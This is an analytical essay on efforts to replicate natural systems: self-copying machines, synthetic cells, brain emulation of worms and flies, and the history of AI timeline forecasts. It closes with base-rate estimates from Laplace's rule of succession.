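The second step, copying the description, avoids an infinite regress. If the machine had to build its description by following instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. Von Neumann instead used the same description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

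Von Neumann proved that the scheme works on an imaginary grid of squares. Physical machines have done much less. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University showed a robot made of four motorised cubes that assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied the cubes ready-made, with their motors and electronics inside. In 2008 a 3D printer from the RepRap project in England printed the plastic parts for a second printer, but people had to buy the motors and circuit boards and assemble it.

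A bacterium makes copies of itself from simple materials, such as sugar and salts. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, wants to build a machine that could reproduce on the Moon from what is available there. He is working on printing electric motors from basic materials, because a machine that can't make its own motors will always depend on a factory. He also explains that engineers find living materials hard to copy because organisms grow them chemically at a microscopic scale, while factories use heat and assemble large pieces.

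### Building a cell

Biologists have tried to find the simplest possible cell by removing genes from a bacterium. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States replaced a bacterium's genome with a synthetic one. Hutchison and colleagues then cut the number of genes from 901 to 473 (*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, 2016). The resulting cell grows and divides, but the team did not know the function of 149 of its genes, almost a third of the total.

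The cell also divided into offspring of irregular shapes and sizes. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that putting back seven genes corrected this. Five of the seven had no known function. Other scientists have since worked out what some of the original 149 do, but biologists had made the cell work by trial and error before they understood many of its parts.

This work began with a living cell, which supplied the membrane and all the machinery that reads DNA. A harder goal is to build a dividing cell from molecules that are not alive. In *What is mimicked by biomimicry?*, Zwart calls a self-reproducing synthetic cell the "Grail of synthetic biology" and describes a Dutch project, launched in 2017, to make one. Ellery, writing before anyone had built such a cell, cites an estimate that it would need only 151 genes, far fewer than 473. The estimate is so low partly because it leaves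 out the enzymes that make small molecules such as lipids; researchers would have to supply these molecules.

Chemists can reproduce several of the steps separately. In an experiment that Ellery describes, an enzyme copied RNA inside a bubble of fatty acid while the bubble grew and divided. But the bubble could not make more of the enzyme, so each generation would contain less of it. Zhanar Abil, Christophe Danelon and colleagues went further in 2024, using DNA that encoded the proteins that copied it. This DNA evolved over several rounds inside lipid bubbles, but the researchers supplied purified bacterial machinery to make the proteins and moved the DNA into fresh bubbles between rounds.

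In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported bubbles that form from a few simple chemicals under green light and then release material that forms new bubbles. The bubbles contain no biological molecules. They also have no genes, so they lack the written description in von Neumann's scheme.

The hardest step in building a synthetic cell is making its parts work together. The membrane has to grow at the same pace as its contents, the DNA has to finish copying before the cell splits, and the cell has to rebuild the machinery that makes its proteins. Nobody has yet built a cell from non-living parts that does all of this, so whether it can be done remains an open question.

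### What a copied brain needs

Chalmers's argument for AI relies on emulating a brain in a computer, usually called whole brain emulation. Whether the result would have a mind is a separate question. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, explained that emulation requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a working model and running the model on a large enough computer.

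The scan has to provide a connectome, a map of every neuron and every connection, or synapse, between them. Researchers make one by cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The map does not show how strong each connection is, how that strength changes with experience, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers must also test the finished model by comparing its behaviour with the animal's in situations that nobody used to build it.

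### The worm with 302 neurons

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published the connectome (the neural wiring map) of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons and several thousand connections between them. Forty years later, no model built from the map reproduces the full range of the worm's behaviour.

Simulating the worm's neurons takes little computing power, but researchers lack data about how the neurons work. The 1986 map does not show which connections excite a neuron and which inhibit it. Most of the worm's neurons also respond by degrees, whereas human neurons mostly fire in all-or-nothing pulses, so a simulation needs their response curves. Some neurons also release chemicals that drift to neurons they are not connected to.

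Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton measured how much this matters in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of the drifting chemicals. A model fitted to their measurements predicted the worm's neural activity better than one based on the connectome.

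A team led from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published one of the most complete models of the worm in 2024. It places 136 simulated neurons in a simulated body, which wriggles towards food as a real worm does. The team adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. They also trained the link between neurons and muscles separately, so the model doesn't show that a map of the connections is enough to reproduce the worm's movement.

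### A human brain within ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was simulating a small piece of rat brain.

Later that year IBM announced a simulation with more than a billion neurons, as many as a cat's cortex, and Markram called it a hoax because its neurons were far too simple. His own best-known result, in 2015, was a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. His team measured a sample of neurons and used rules to estimate where the rest would touch, rather than mapping the actual connections.

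Markram's forecast had failed by 2019, and lack of money does little to explain why. In 2013 the European Union selected his Human Brain Project as a ten-year programme, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 objecting to its aims and management, and he lost control of it the next year. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced brain atlases and computing tools, but no simulated human brain.

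Computers have continued to improve. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, about 300 times as many as Markram's team had simulated ten years earlier. But like Markram's team, they had to estimate most of the connections, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

### The fly

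In 2024, the largest complete map of an adult animal's brain was of a female fruit fly. FlyWire, an international group, traced its 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software also estimated from images of the brain which chemical each neuron releases, which usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to its resting level unless other neurons push it up or down:

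rate of change of voltage = (resting voltage − voltage + input) ÷ time constant

When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron it connects to then receives an input of:

sign × number of synapses × w

The sign is +1 for excitatory neurons and −1 for inhibitory ones. The value of w is the same for every synapse, and the team chose it to give a realistic response in the feeding circuit.

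The model works surprisingly well for something so simple. When the team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. The team also used this model of the fly's wiring to predict which other neurons could trigger or block the movement, and experiments on living flies mostly confirmed the predictions.

The model still leaves out much of the fly. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, but the team assumed that all neurons have the same electrical properties and are silent until stimulated. The model omits chemicals that drift through the brain, and its connections never change, so it can't learn. Its successes are also limited to feeding and grooming, where signals travel a fairly short path from sense organ to muscle.

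In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Some people called it the first uploaded animal, although the map covers only the brain and leaves out the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls its legs. The company picked a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and linked them to existing software for moving the body. The brain model could trigger walking, and that software determined how the legs moved.

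Better data are becoming available. In 2025 researchers released maps that join the fly's brain to its nerve cord. The same year, the MICrONS project in the United States published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons, made while the mouse was alive. Having both from one animal lets researchers begin to check how far wiring predicts activity in a mammal.

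### Separable functions and whole systems

Machines replaced separable biological functions early, but it is still an open question whether technology can replicate systems that build and repair themselves. The National Research Council's *Catalyzing Inquiry at the Interface of Computing and Biology* (2005) suggests that this is because evolution selects for many abilities at once, so copying one function of a living system requires separating it from the parts that don't contribute to it. This was easy for the removal of urea but hard for the work of the liver. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be left out of a copy.

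The total artificial heart does not fit this pattern well. Pumping is as separable as any function in the body, as the experts of 1964 recognized, but they underestimated how hard it is to make a machine that runs for years inside the body, where nobody can maintain it. A natural heart lasts because it repairs itself. Separability therefore helped most when people could repair the machine from outside the body, as they do with dialysis.

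This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and it is easier to tell which functions are separable after someone has separated them. Still, it suggests that human-level AI would avoid the problem that kept the artificial heart from succeeding, because a computer in a data centre doesn't have to grow or heal, and technicians can replace its parts while another machine takes over the work. But if intellectual work depends on many abilities that engineers can't separate from one another, AI would face the same problem as the artificial liver.

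## Predictions of human-level machines since 1955

AI researchers have been forecasting thinking machines for about seventy years. Many of the dates they predicted have passed, and most of the early ones were far too soon. But popular histories exaggerate some of the forecasts, and several people who expected little from AI were also wrong.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They gave no date for this, and their claim about the summer was much smaller. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts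 or improve themselves.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, because all the tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers claimed. That is a fair judgement of the organisers' hopes, since McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought. But it is harsh on the proposal itself, which predicted a significant advance on one or more problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program to the workshop that proved theorems in logic, which arguably counts as such an advance.

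The organisers had reasons for confidence. They had often turned complicated problems into simple models that worked, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. Computers were already doing calculations that previously only skilled people could do, and nobody yet had evidence that understanding a sentence was harder. The organisers were making the inductive argument on a small scale, reasoning from problems they had solved to one that looked similar. However, the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that thinking doesn't require most of what the brain does.

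### Four predictions for 1967

In a talk in November 1957, which he published with Newell the next year, Simon made four predictions for the following ten years.

| Prediction | By 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Programs played like amateurs | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
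| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Computers had composed music, but few critics admired it | In the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's pieces for Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | No | No |

All four predictions missed their deadline. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. The theorem prediction is harder to judge, because the program found the proof but a person had posed the problem. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics we ask. Psychologists started to describe the mind as a processor of information, but they never wrote most of their theories as programs.

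Chess mattered to these researchers because many of them believed that a machine would need the core of human thought to play it well. Deep Blue disproved this by playing better than any person while being unable to do anything else, which shows that forecasters can correctly predict a milestone but misjudge its significance.

### Simon, Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates this prediction to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Other writers usually date it to 1965.

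Simon's famous sentence was wrong whether or not he meant human-level AI, but he probably did mean it. Muehlhauser doubts this because the same passage predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even in jobs that machines do better. If a machine is a hundred times as good as a person at accounting and only twice as good at driving a digger, it may make economic sense to have the person drive the digger. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still have work, and he called the first claim technological and the second economic.

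Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s, and he was wrong. In 1961, when he was 33, he had said more cautiously that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, which ended in 2016.

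The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser found no copy of it. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot described in the article, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A denial from someone who has been proved wrong is weak evidence by itself, but Darrach's other mistakes are reason enough to leave the quotation out of any tally of failed promises.

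The British mathematician I. J. Good published several predictions of when intelligent machines would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, and in 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had become about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970.

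### How common was the optimism?

Simon, Minsky and Good were not typical. Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, but he found that most early AI publications contain no forecast. Sceptics may have had less reason to write one. In 1961, Minsky told a panel that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

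In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie conducted the first survey of researchers, asking 67 people working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% expected this within twenty years, 32% within twenty to fifty years and 42% later than that. The first group's prediction had failed by 1992. The largest group expected it after 2022, and some experts still think human-level machines are decades away.

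After 1973 few experts said human-level AI might come soon. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. At a conference panel in 1984, older researchers who had learned from the first boom warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a phrase historians have used since.

### What the collected forecasts show

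The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies risks from AI, had two people search the online literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which included a date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduced each dated prediction to a single year and published their analysis in 2012.

Over a third of the dated predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts and non-experts both did this, as did people whose predicted dates had already passed. The predictions were also widely scattered, with no sign that forecasters were converging on a date. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

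Armstrong and colleagues conclude that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI are little better than guesses. The standard deviations alone don't show this, because two groups' predictions can be equally spread out and still differ in accuracy. Better support comes from research showing that experts judge well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, like weather forecasting. Human-level AI will arrive only once, and a forecaster may wait decades to find out whether a date was right.

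The sample is also narrow. In a version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992. The people who collected the data had ties to the futurists, and a search that began among university researchers might have found something different. The sample does show a habit of predicting AI in about twenty years, but we can't tell how common that habit was among people who knew the field.

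Forecasts of computing in general have done better. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements and gave to nine volunteers. The volunteers judged 42% of them true or weakly true, a respectable share for predictions that were often quite specific. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%.

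### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Kurzweil relied on a method that doesn't require anyone to know how to build a mind. The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does and then works out when computers will be able to do as much at an affordable price. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one of the clearest versions. The calculation in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, runs as follows:

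1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. A computer therefore needs 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second to match a retina.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions per second.
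5. Machines that do human work will make economic sense when that much computing costs about $1,000.

The last step is to forecast prices. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec mentions a $1,600 laptop that ran at more than 500 million instructions per second, or about 300 million per $1,000. To reach 100 trillion, that figure had to double about 18 times. If it doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was then doing, the date would be about 2017. Doubling every eighteen months gives about 2027, which is within the 2020s, as Moravec predicted, and doubling every two years gives about 2036.

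In the fourth step, Moravec mistakenly gives the retina an area of less than one square centimetre, when a human retina covers about eleven. With the correct area and his own figure of half a millimetre for the thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 trillion instructions per second. Yet if computing power for a given price doubles every eighteen months, this correction makes the predicted date only about eight years earlier. Because growth is exponential, errors in the estimate for the brain change the date relatively little, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

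Moravec tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated Deep Blue, which played about as well as Kasparov, at 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate of the brain equally well.

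His hardware forecast has largely come true. In 2022 Nvidia released a $1,600 graphics card that could do about 80 trillion calculations per second. Per $1,000, that is half of his original target and well above the corrected one. But such hardware cannot think like a person without suitable programs, so his date for human-level AI also depends on the assumption that those programs will follow soon after the hardware.

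### Did Moravec predict 2010?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010, based on the real Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. If the real Moravec had made this prediction, the method would clearly have failed.

Several readers objected. Paul Christiano quoted the passage that he took to be the source. Moravec estimated at the time that matching the brain would take ten trillion operations per second. In the passage, he says that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Another reader pointed to a section of the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. A third argued that Moravec thought cheap computing would allow serious research to begin, and that intelligent machines would come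 later.

Yudkowsky replied that the 1998 paper came ten years after the 1988 book, and that Moravec may have revised his argument once his earlier prediction looked less likely. That is a fair reason for caution about the paper, but both passages readers quoted come from the book. In them, Moravec predicted a supercomputer for 2010 and a human-level machine for about 2028. The supercomputer came early. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) reports that several machines passed ten trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech built a cheap one from 1,100 Macintosh computers.

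Moravec later became more cautious. He raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, because he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and neurons in the brain are larger. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he called his time scale "probably too bold in the short run". By 1999 he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. None of his dates for human-level machines has passed yet.

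### Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's objection

Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Modern AI systems also have to be trained, which takes far more computing than running them for a second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that estimates the computing needed for training. She was forecasting transformative AI, which is not quite the same as human-level AI. It means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

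Her main calculation starts with a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. Yudkowsky gives the central figures as 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ rounds of training, in each of which the network adjusts itself slightly. If each round covers one second of the network's experience, the total is:

10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations

Some skills take longer to learn because the results of an action appear later. If the network has to run for a day before anyone can tell whether it did well, the total rises by a factor of 86,400, to about 10³⁴. Cotra repeated the estimate from other starting points, including the experience a person learns from in a lifetime and the computing needed to rerun evolution, and gave each a weight. She then estimated when a developer could afford the computing, given that chips get cheaper, budgets grow and better algorithms halve the computing required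 every two to three years. Her median was about 2050, with a wide range on both sides. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Yudkowsky thinks no such calculation can give a date. In his view, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. We can graph only the first of these. He compares these forecasts to predicting AI from energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected human-level AI as soon as a computer could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently.

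He also tests Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If algorithms become twice as efficient every two or three years, he says, then someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. He finds this absurd because nobody in 2006 knew how to train deep neural networks well. Cotra replied in a comment that her estimate allows a good team a few years to develop its methods. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing, though she wasn't sure how much more.

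Data on chess programs support both views. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. With modern algorithms, Fritz would have needed about a fiftieth of the computing to win, while modern hardware would have made the same performance more than 1,000 times cheaper. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But algorithms matter much more for playing as well as the programs of 2015, because the old ones hardly improve however much computing they get. Carl Shulman, another commenter, concluded that computing deserves the most attention in forecasts because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, whereas the number of researchers has grown by only a few.

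Yudkowsky is right that computing power alone can't predict when people will invent something whose design nobody knows. Langley's full-size aeroplane had plenty of power but still fell into the river. Estimates based on computing power can, however, make some dates less plausible than others. A machine with a millionth of the brain's computing power was unlikely to think like a person, and Yudkowsky offers no better way to choose among the remaining dates. He advises people to expect no more than about two years' warning.

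The method's record is too short to show that it is "The Trick That Never Works", as Yudkowsky calls it in his subtitle. Most of the dates it has produced, including 2028, 2040 and 2050, are still in the future. Christiano pointed out that anyone who says a method fails should say what they are comparing it with. Yudkowsky's own early guesses, which he openly acknowledges, were no better. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, and he once wore a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005".

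### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. In 1965 he wrote a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, an American research institute. He noticed that researchers would solve an easy version of a problem, promise much more, run into unexpected difficulties and give up in disappointment. Alchemists, he wrote, were so encouraged by early successes that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by chemistry.

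Dreyfus argued that people understand language and recognise objects by using context and unconscious processes, and that programs made of explicit rules would struggle with both tasks. Armstrong and colleagues call this astoundingly prescient for an outsider. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, but he agrees that most of its criticisms were correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

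Dreyfus remarked that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 Mac Hack, a new program from MIT, beat Dreyfus himself. AI researchers enjoyed this, but he answered that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. If he meant only that strong play was a long way off, he was right. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, and no computer beat him in a match until 1989.

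Dreyfus went wrong when he moved from describing the programs of his day to judging what was possible. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since beaten chess champions and learned to translate. Muehlhauser defends him by saying that he used "digital computer" loosely, for a computer that follows hand-written rules. Dreyfus's denial was wrong if taken literally, but it mostly held up on Muehlhauser's reading, because the systems that overcame his objections learn from examples. The same is true of his comparison with alchemy, since people can now make gold, but not by the alchemists' methods.

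A reader in 1965 would have found it hard to know that Dreyfus was worth listening to. Four years earlier another outsider, the librarian Mortimer Taube, had published an attack on AI. He argued that a famous theorem about the limits of formal logic rules out intelligent machines, but didn't explain why it doesn't rule out intelligent brains. He seemed to believe that machines can't learn, yet admitted that a program had learned to play draughts. Shannon would have been a safer guide. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns might need a new kind of computer, in which many components together perform each function and no single component has a job that anyone can describe. This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks run on ordinary digital chips.

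### Forecasts that progress overtook

Since about 2014, AI has often advanced faster than forecast. That year Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional. AlphaGo did so in less than two years.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it a 9% chance, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 2%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level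 in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

These examples don't show that forecasts of human-level AI are also too slow, because each concerns a test with a clear score, and developers work hard on such tests. As chess showed, a machine can pass a test that people thought would require general intelligence without having any. The errors do show that forecasters don't always expect too much from AI, and that correcting for that tendency after 2014 would often have made forecasts worse.

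### The dates on offer in 2026

By late 2026 the leading forecasts ranged from 2028 to the next century. Much of the range comes from different definitions of success.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must converse capably by text, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a mathematics exam for school-leavers and learn an old video game. To meet the criteria in the other question, a system must get through a longer and more adversarial conversation, do well in coding and many academic subjects, and assemble a model car from instructions.

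The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at practically all mental work, a higher intellectual standard but one that doesn't require a robot. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, showed this happening in 2027, but by November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". In an April 2026 update, he, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

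The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of its expert panel will agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no serious disruption to science.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
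| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | around 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |

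The institute's dates are conditional on AI of this kind arriving before 2100, to which its panel gave a median probability of 80%. Without that condition, the median date would be later than 2050, in the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

The AI Impacts figures show how much the wording of a question matters. In 2023, researchers' median date for when machines could do every task was 2047, but their median for when machines could fully take over every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap can't reflect any difference in what the researchers knew about AI. The answers also change quickly. In 2022, the median date for every task was 2060, thirteen years later than in the 2023 survey.

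## What probability the record supports

Experts have been poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, so some forecasters look instead at how similar efforts turned out. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar, and find its base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. This works well for an insurer, which has thousands of similar drivers to count, but attempts to copy nature are few and differ greatly, and many are unfinished.

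The table lists ten attempts. Each promise is an early forecast, plan or design, though not always the first. A case is closed once the capability is in practical use.

| Capability | Promise | First demonstration | Practical use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1896 | 1903 | 1910s | Closed |
| Gold from other metals | 1911 | 1941 | None | Open |
| Artificial photosynthesis | 1912 | 1972 | None | Open |
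| Dialysis | None well known | 1945 | 1960 | Closed |
| Machine that copies itself from raw materials | Late 1940s | None | None | Open |
| Fusion power | 1955 | 2022 | None | Open |
| Chess at champion level | 1957 | 1997 | 2000s | Closed |
| Permanent artificial heart | 1964 | 2001 | None | Open |
| Simulated human brain | 2009 | None | None | Open |
| Living cell built from non-living parts | 2017 | None | None | Open |

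Several of these dates are debatable. We date fusion to the National Ignition Facility's 2022 shot, but a stricter standard would require a machine that produces more electricity than it uses. Flight would appear to have taken much longer if we counted from Cayley's fixed wing of about 1800 instead of Langley's forecast. We left human-level AI out of the table because its outcome is what we want to predict.

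### Counting successes

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If *s* of *n* cases have succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three successes in three cases give a probability of 4/5 rather than certainty.

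Seven of the ten capabilities have reached a demonstration and three have reached practical use. The rule gives very different answers depending on what we do with the rest:

| What counts as success | Leaving out unfinished cases | Counting unfinished cases as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 8/9, or 89% | 8/12, or 67% |
| Practical use | 4/5, or 80% | 4/12, or 33% |

Leaving out the unfinished cases guarantees a high estimate. A supporter can always answer "not yet" to a failure, so a case closes only when it succeeds. A list of closed cases therefore contains no failures, and the estimate depends only on the list's length. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who lists fifty successes gets 51/52, or 98%, however many other projects are stuck.

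Counting unfinished cases as failures is also a mistake. By that method, we would have counted flight as a failure in 1900 and chess as one in 1990. The method estimates the share of efforts that have succeeded so far. Unless every unfinished case will fail, that share is lower than the share that will eventually succeed.

The rule also requires the cases to be interchangeable, so that only the number of successes matters, not which cases succeeded. Zabell (1989) traces the long dispute over when the rule is justified, up to the work of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. We know too much about kidneys and chess to treat them as interchangeable. If we think the mind is more like one than the other, that belief should affect our estimate more than the total number of successes does.

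Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that "always" and "never" often deserve special weight at the start. This objection matters here because the claim that technology can replicate everything in nature is an "always" claim. After seven successes in seven cases, Laplace's rule gives only a 50% chance that the next eight will all succeed, and the chance that all future cases will succeed falls towards zero as their number grows.

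*J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes the British biologist's alternative, which can give such a universal claim a positive probability. Suppose we start with a 50% belief that every case succeeds and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible success rates. After seven successes in seven cases, the chance that the next will succeed is 80/81, or 99%, compared with Laplace's 89%. Both calculations use the same evidence and differ only in what we believed beforehand.

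### The next ten years

Laplace's rule can also give a date if we treat each year as a separate attempt. Suppose AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and has now failed for 70 years. The chance that it fails again next year is 71/72. If it does, the chance of failure in the year after is 72/73, and so on for ten years:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

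It makes little difference now whether we count years or months. With months, the answer is 120/961, or 12.5%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects the rule so that the unit of time doesn't matter, and the corrected version also gives 12.5%. The unit would have mattered more in 1956. Laplace's rule would then have given a 91% chance of success within the first ten years if each attempt lasted a year, and 99% if each lasted a month. Both answers are absurdly high because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance.

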